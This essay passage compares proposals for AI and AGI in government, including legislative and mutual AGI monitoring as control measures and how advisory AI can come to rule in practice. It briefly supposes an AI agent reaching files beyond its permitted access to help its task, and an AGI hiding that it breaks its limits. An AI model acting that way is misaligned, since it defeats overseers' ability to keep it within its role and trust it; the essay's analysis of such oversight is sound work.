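The Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, published *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) in May 2026. The paper recommends that the country use AI for document handling, sorting cases and other routine work, and keep people responsible for decisions that affect rights. It warns of "post-democratic drift", in which decisions quietly move to opaque systems while officials remain formally in charge. To prevent this, it would require officials to record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. Contracts would let the state inspect a supplier's models and move them to another provider.

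In their conclusion, they ask when leaders might hand authority to an AGI, whether a crisis such as a cyberattack would prompt it, and what containment measures people would need. They call these questions "beyond the scope of this report" and give no reason, but say that people will need to address them within five years. They also admit that people might be unable to follow an AI's reasoning and improve on its judgements. If so, the recorded judgements would show where the officials disagreed with the AI but would not help them work out who was right.

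Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, goes much further in using AI. He expects the executive to automate first and leave the other branches behind. In the chapter *Rapid fire governance*, he proposes giving Congress AI as strong as the president's and equal computing power. Congress's systems would monitor everything the executive's AI agents did, and Congress could quickly suspend payments for the computing those agents use. The courts would also have AI. Several independent AGIs would audit one another, beginning with systems that people had built and audited before AI took over making new AI.

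Fisher never explicitly rules out government by AGI. He wants people to stay "at the helm" and thinks AI cannot displace them from deciding society's values. They would decide those values in many citizens' assemblies, and government would then serve the people "even when it's no longer strictly by the people". This comes close to Sætra's technocracy, in which people choose the goals and AI does most of the rest. Fisher mainly fears a human tyrant with obedient machines, and he treats AI as the remedy.

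Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, first ask whether to build AGI at all. They argue that a few companies should not make that choice for everyone, and that societies have stopped technologies before, as with human cloning. In their view, asking the public for "inputs" is not enough if investors still set the agenda. They suggest that a democratic path to AGI would probably need a large public research programme alongside the private ones.

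They expect that an AGI better than most people at every cognitive task would also be better at governing. This doesn't follow, because their AGI need only match the median person, and governments can hire people who are far better at drafting laws or running hospitals. The rest of their argument is plausible if the AGI is more capable. People would first let it carry out tasks, then choose them, and eventually set society's priorities. In *AGI and Democracy*, a slightly fuller version of the essay, they ask whether people want to give up responsibility for their values because a system performs so well.

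Lazar and Pascal also reject as inadequate the safeguard Fisher relies on most, which is to have some AGIs control others. They argue that institutions run by people must exercise meaningful control. They call it a "doomed project" to automate a task and rely on people to intervene at critical moments. This overstates the problem, since pilots sometimes take over from an autopilot successfully. But pilots train for this and can usually tell when something is wrong, and neither may be true of a legislator supervising an AGI.

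| Proposal | What it admits | What it excludes | Stated reason | Temporary or principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gooen | AI that monitors and advises leaders and jointly authorises sensitive actions | Replacing leaders with an untested AGI, or top executives any time soon | Safety, and the need to build confidence gradually | Temporary, with no date |
| Rivelli | An AGI that designs algorithms for people to approve | Direct AGI control of critical systems | Probabilistic systems are unpredictable, and people should keep control and accountability | Open-ended, but based largely on how current AI works |
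| Henderson and Scrimgeour | AI for routine work, with people responsible for decisions that affect rights | Discussion of handing authority to an AGI | None, beyond the paper's scope | Temporary: people must address it within five years |
| Fisher | AI throughout all three branches | Nothing explicitly, though people keep the choice of values | None given for excluding AGI rule | Not stated |
| Lazar and Pascal | AI that supports participation, and AGI itself if the public authorises it | Technocratic rule by AGI | People should govern themselves as equals | Principled |

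### Whether the reasons hold

Safety is the most urgent reason, because a limited role protects people only if the system stays within it. Suppose an agency gives an AI agent access to one set of files, and the agent finds a way into another set because those files would help with its task. The limits on its role would have failed even though it was not trying to govern.

This is a particular difficulty for Gooen's proposal. His monitors would have no executive powers, but they would need access to the private communications of the country's most powerful people. A monitor that exceeded its permissions could leak secrets or give one politician material to use against another. Rivelli's design is safer in this respect, since a conventional program can search another agency's files only if someone has written code for it to do so. His AGI would still need tight restrictions while writing the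 programs.

This danger is a good reason to keep a system away from power until developers can show that it respects its limits. A future AGI might respect them more reliably than current systems do, or might only be better at hiding that it doesn't. If developers could prove that an AGI respected its limits, the safety argument against rule by AGI would be much weaker. In the introduction to *Liberty by Design*, for example, Fisher sets aside the question of how to control AI that is smarter than people, and asks readers to imagine that AI is already safe and does what its users want. He therefore can't use safety to explain why people should stay in charge, and would need an argument about self-government, such as Lazar and Pascal's.

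Excluding AGI also would not remove the danger of a leader using AI to dominate everyone else, since Rozenshtein argues that this does not require AGI. Rivelli ends with a similar concern about who will control the prompts. He thinks this is the old problem of who holds power, and compares it with the control of nuclear weapons. But the comparison understates how much everyday power could move to whoever instructs the AGI, because a president cannot use nuclear weapons for routine work such as deciding large numbers of benefit claims.

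Accountability is a more lasting reason to exclude AGI rule, because greater accuracy alone would not give citizens anyone to question. Rivelli's framework handles accountability well. If parliament adopted a program that wrongly refused claims, voters would know who had chosen it, and a court could examine the code that produced the refusal. However, a law could also make a minister answer for an AGI's decisions, so accountability is a reason to exclude AGI rule mainly when the minister could not understand or correct what the AGI did. In that case, it is an equally strong reason not to let her sign whatever the AGI recommends.

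Some of the permitted uses are as open to the feasibility objection as AGI rule is. One reader of Gooen's post thought that politics and bureaucracy, more than technology, keep organisations from adopting better practices. Another had spent six months on similar tools and found that people were not very excited about a version for "aligning" management teams. This is one person's experience, but it fits the problem that leaders would have to approve the systems that monitor them. Gooen's answer is outside pressure, especially regulation of AI companies. Ministers who refused to be monitored by AI would be unlikely to accept being replaced by an AGI, although they might welcome one that replaced their staff.

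None of the five proposals excludes rule by AGI because of opinion polls. The surveys would give them some support, since very few respondents in the ninth Global Dialogue wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. But opinions can change, especially if services improve. A favourable poll would also fall short of the authorisation that Lazar and Pascal demand, which requires the public to make a choice. They leave open whether citizens could vote to be ruled by an AGI. Such a vote would be democratic when it happened, but people who were children at the time would live under a ruler they had never chosen and might be unable to remove. Anyone who values self-government for the reasons Lazar and Pascal give should therefore want every later electorate to be able to reverse the decision.

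The remaining reason for leaving out AGI is to keep a proposal manageable. An author can reasonably write about benefit claims without discussing AGI, and a paper that tried to settle everything would not help someone who has to buy software next month. This works as long as the recommendations don't depend on the omitted question, but some of Henderson and Scrimgeour's do. They want New Zealand to set limits on autonomy before AI agents become normal, and it can hardly do so without deciding whether an emergency would justify lifting them. A ten-year contract signed by a ministry in 2026 would also run for five years past the date by which they think people must have faced the question of AGI.

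### Advice that officials always follow

All of these exclusions could hold in law but fail in practice. An AGI might have no power except to give advice, while officials followed its advice every time. Their constant agreement would not be enough to show that the AGI ruled. A harbour master who closes the port whenever forecasters predict a severe storm is not ruled by them, because she has decided which risks to accept, they tell her whether a storm is coming, and she soon finds out whether they were right.

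The procedure Henderson and Scrimgeour propose could help an agency tell the difference. Suppose two officials each decide 1,000 claims and record their own view before they see the AGI's. The first disagrees with the AGI in 120 cases and changes her mind in 114 of them. The second disagrees in 6 cases and keeps his view in all of them. Both end up agreeing with the AGI in 99.4 percent of cases, but it changed 114 of her decisions and none of his.

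Even those 114 changes would not prove that the AGI ruled her. It might have pointed out a medical letter she had overlooked, which would be a good reason to change her mind. The agency would have to examine whether she could explain the changes from the evidence, and whether she also gave way when the AGI was wrong. It would need to watch for officials who entered a careless first answer because they expected to adopt the AGI's anyway. The records would also not show any earlier influence, such as the AGI choosing which claims she saw or writing the summary on which she based her first view.

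An AGI that advises officials rules in practice when they lack the time, knowledge or protection from blame to refuse its advice. The subject of the advice matters too. An official who accepts the AGI's estimate of how many claimants will return to work still has a policy to decide. If she also accepts its view of how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, she has little left to decide. An adviser could reach this point by the same routes through which Rost expects a formal mandate to grow, and it would not need a vote to extend its powers.

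An AGI that officials always obey still differs from one that holds power by law. In the first case, a claimant can argue in court that the official failed to exercise her own judgement. A new government can also stop taking the AGI's advice on its first day, without amending a statute or asking the AGI to give up any power. But it could do this only if it still had people who knew how to write a disability policy and decide a claim without the AGI.
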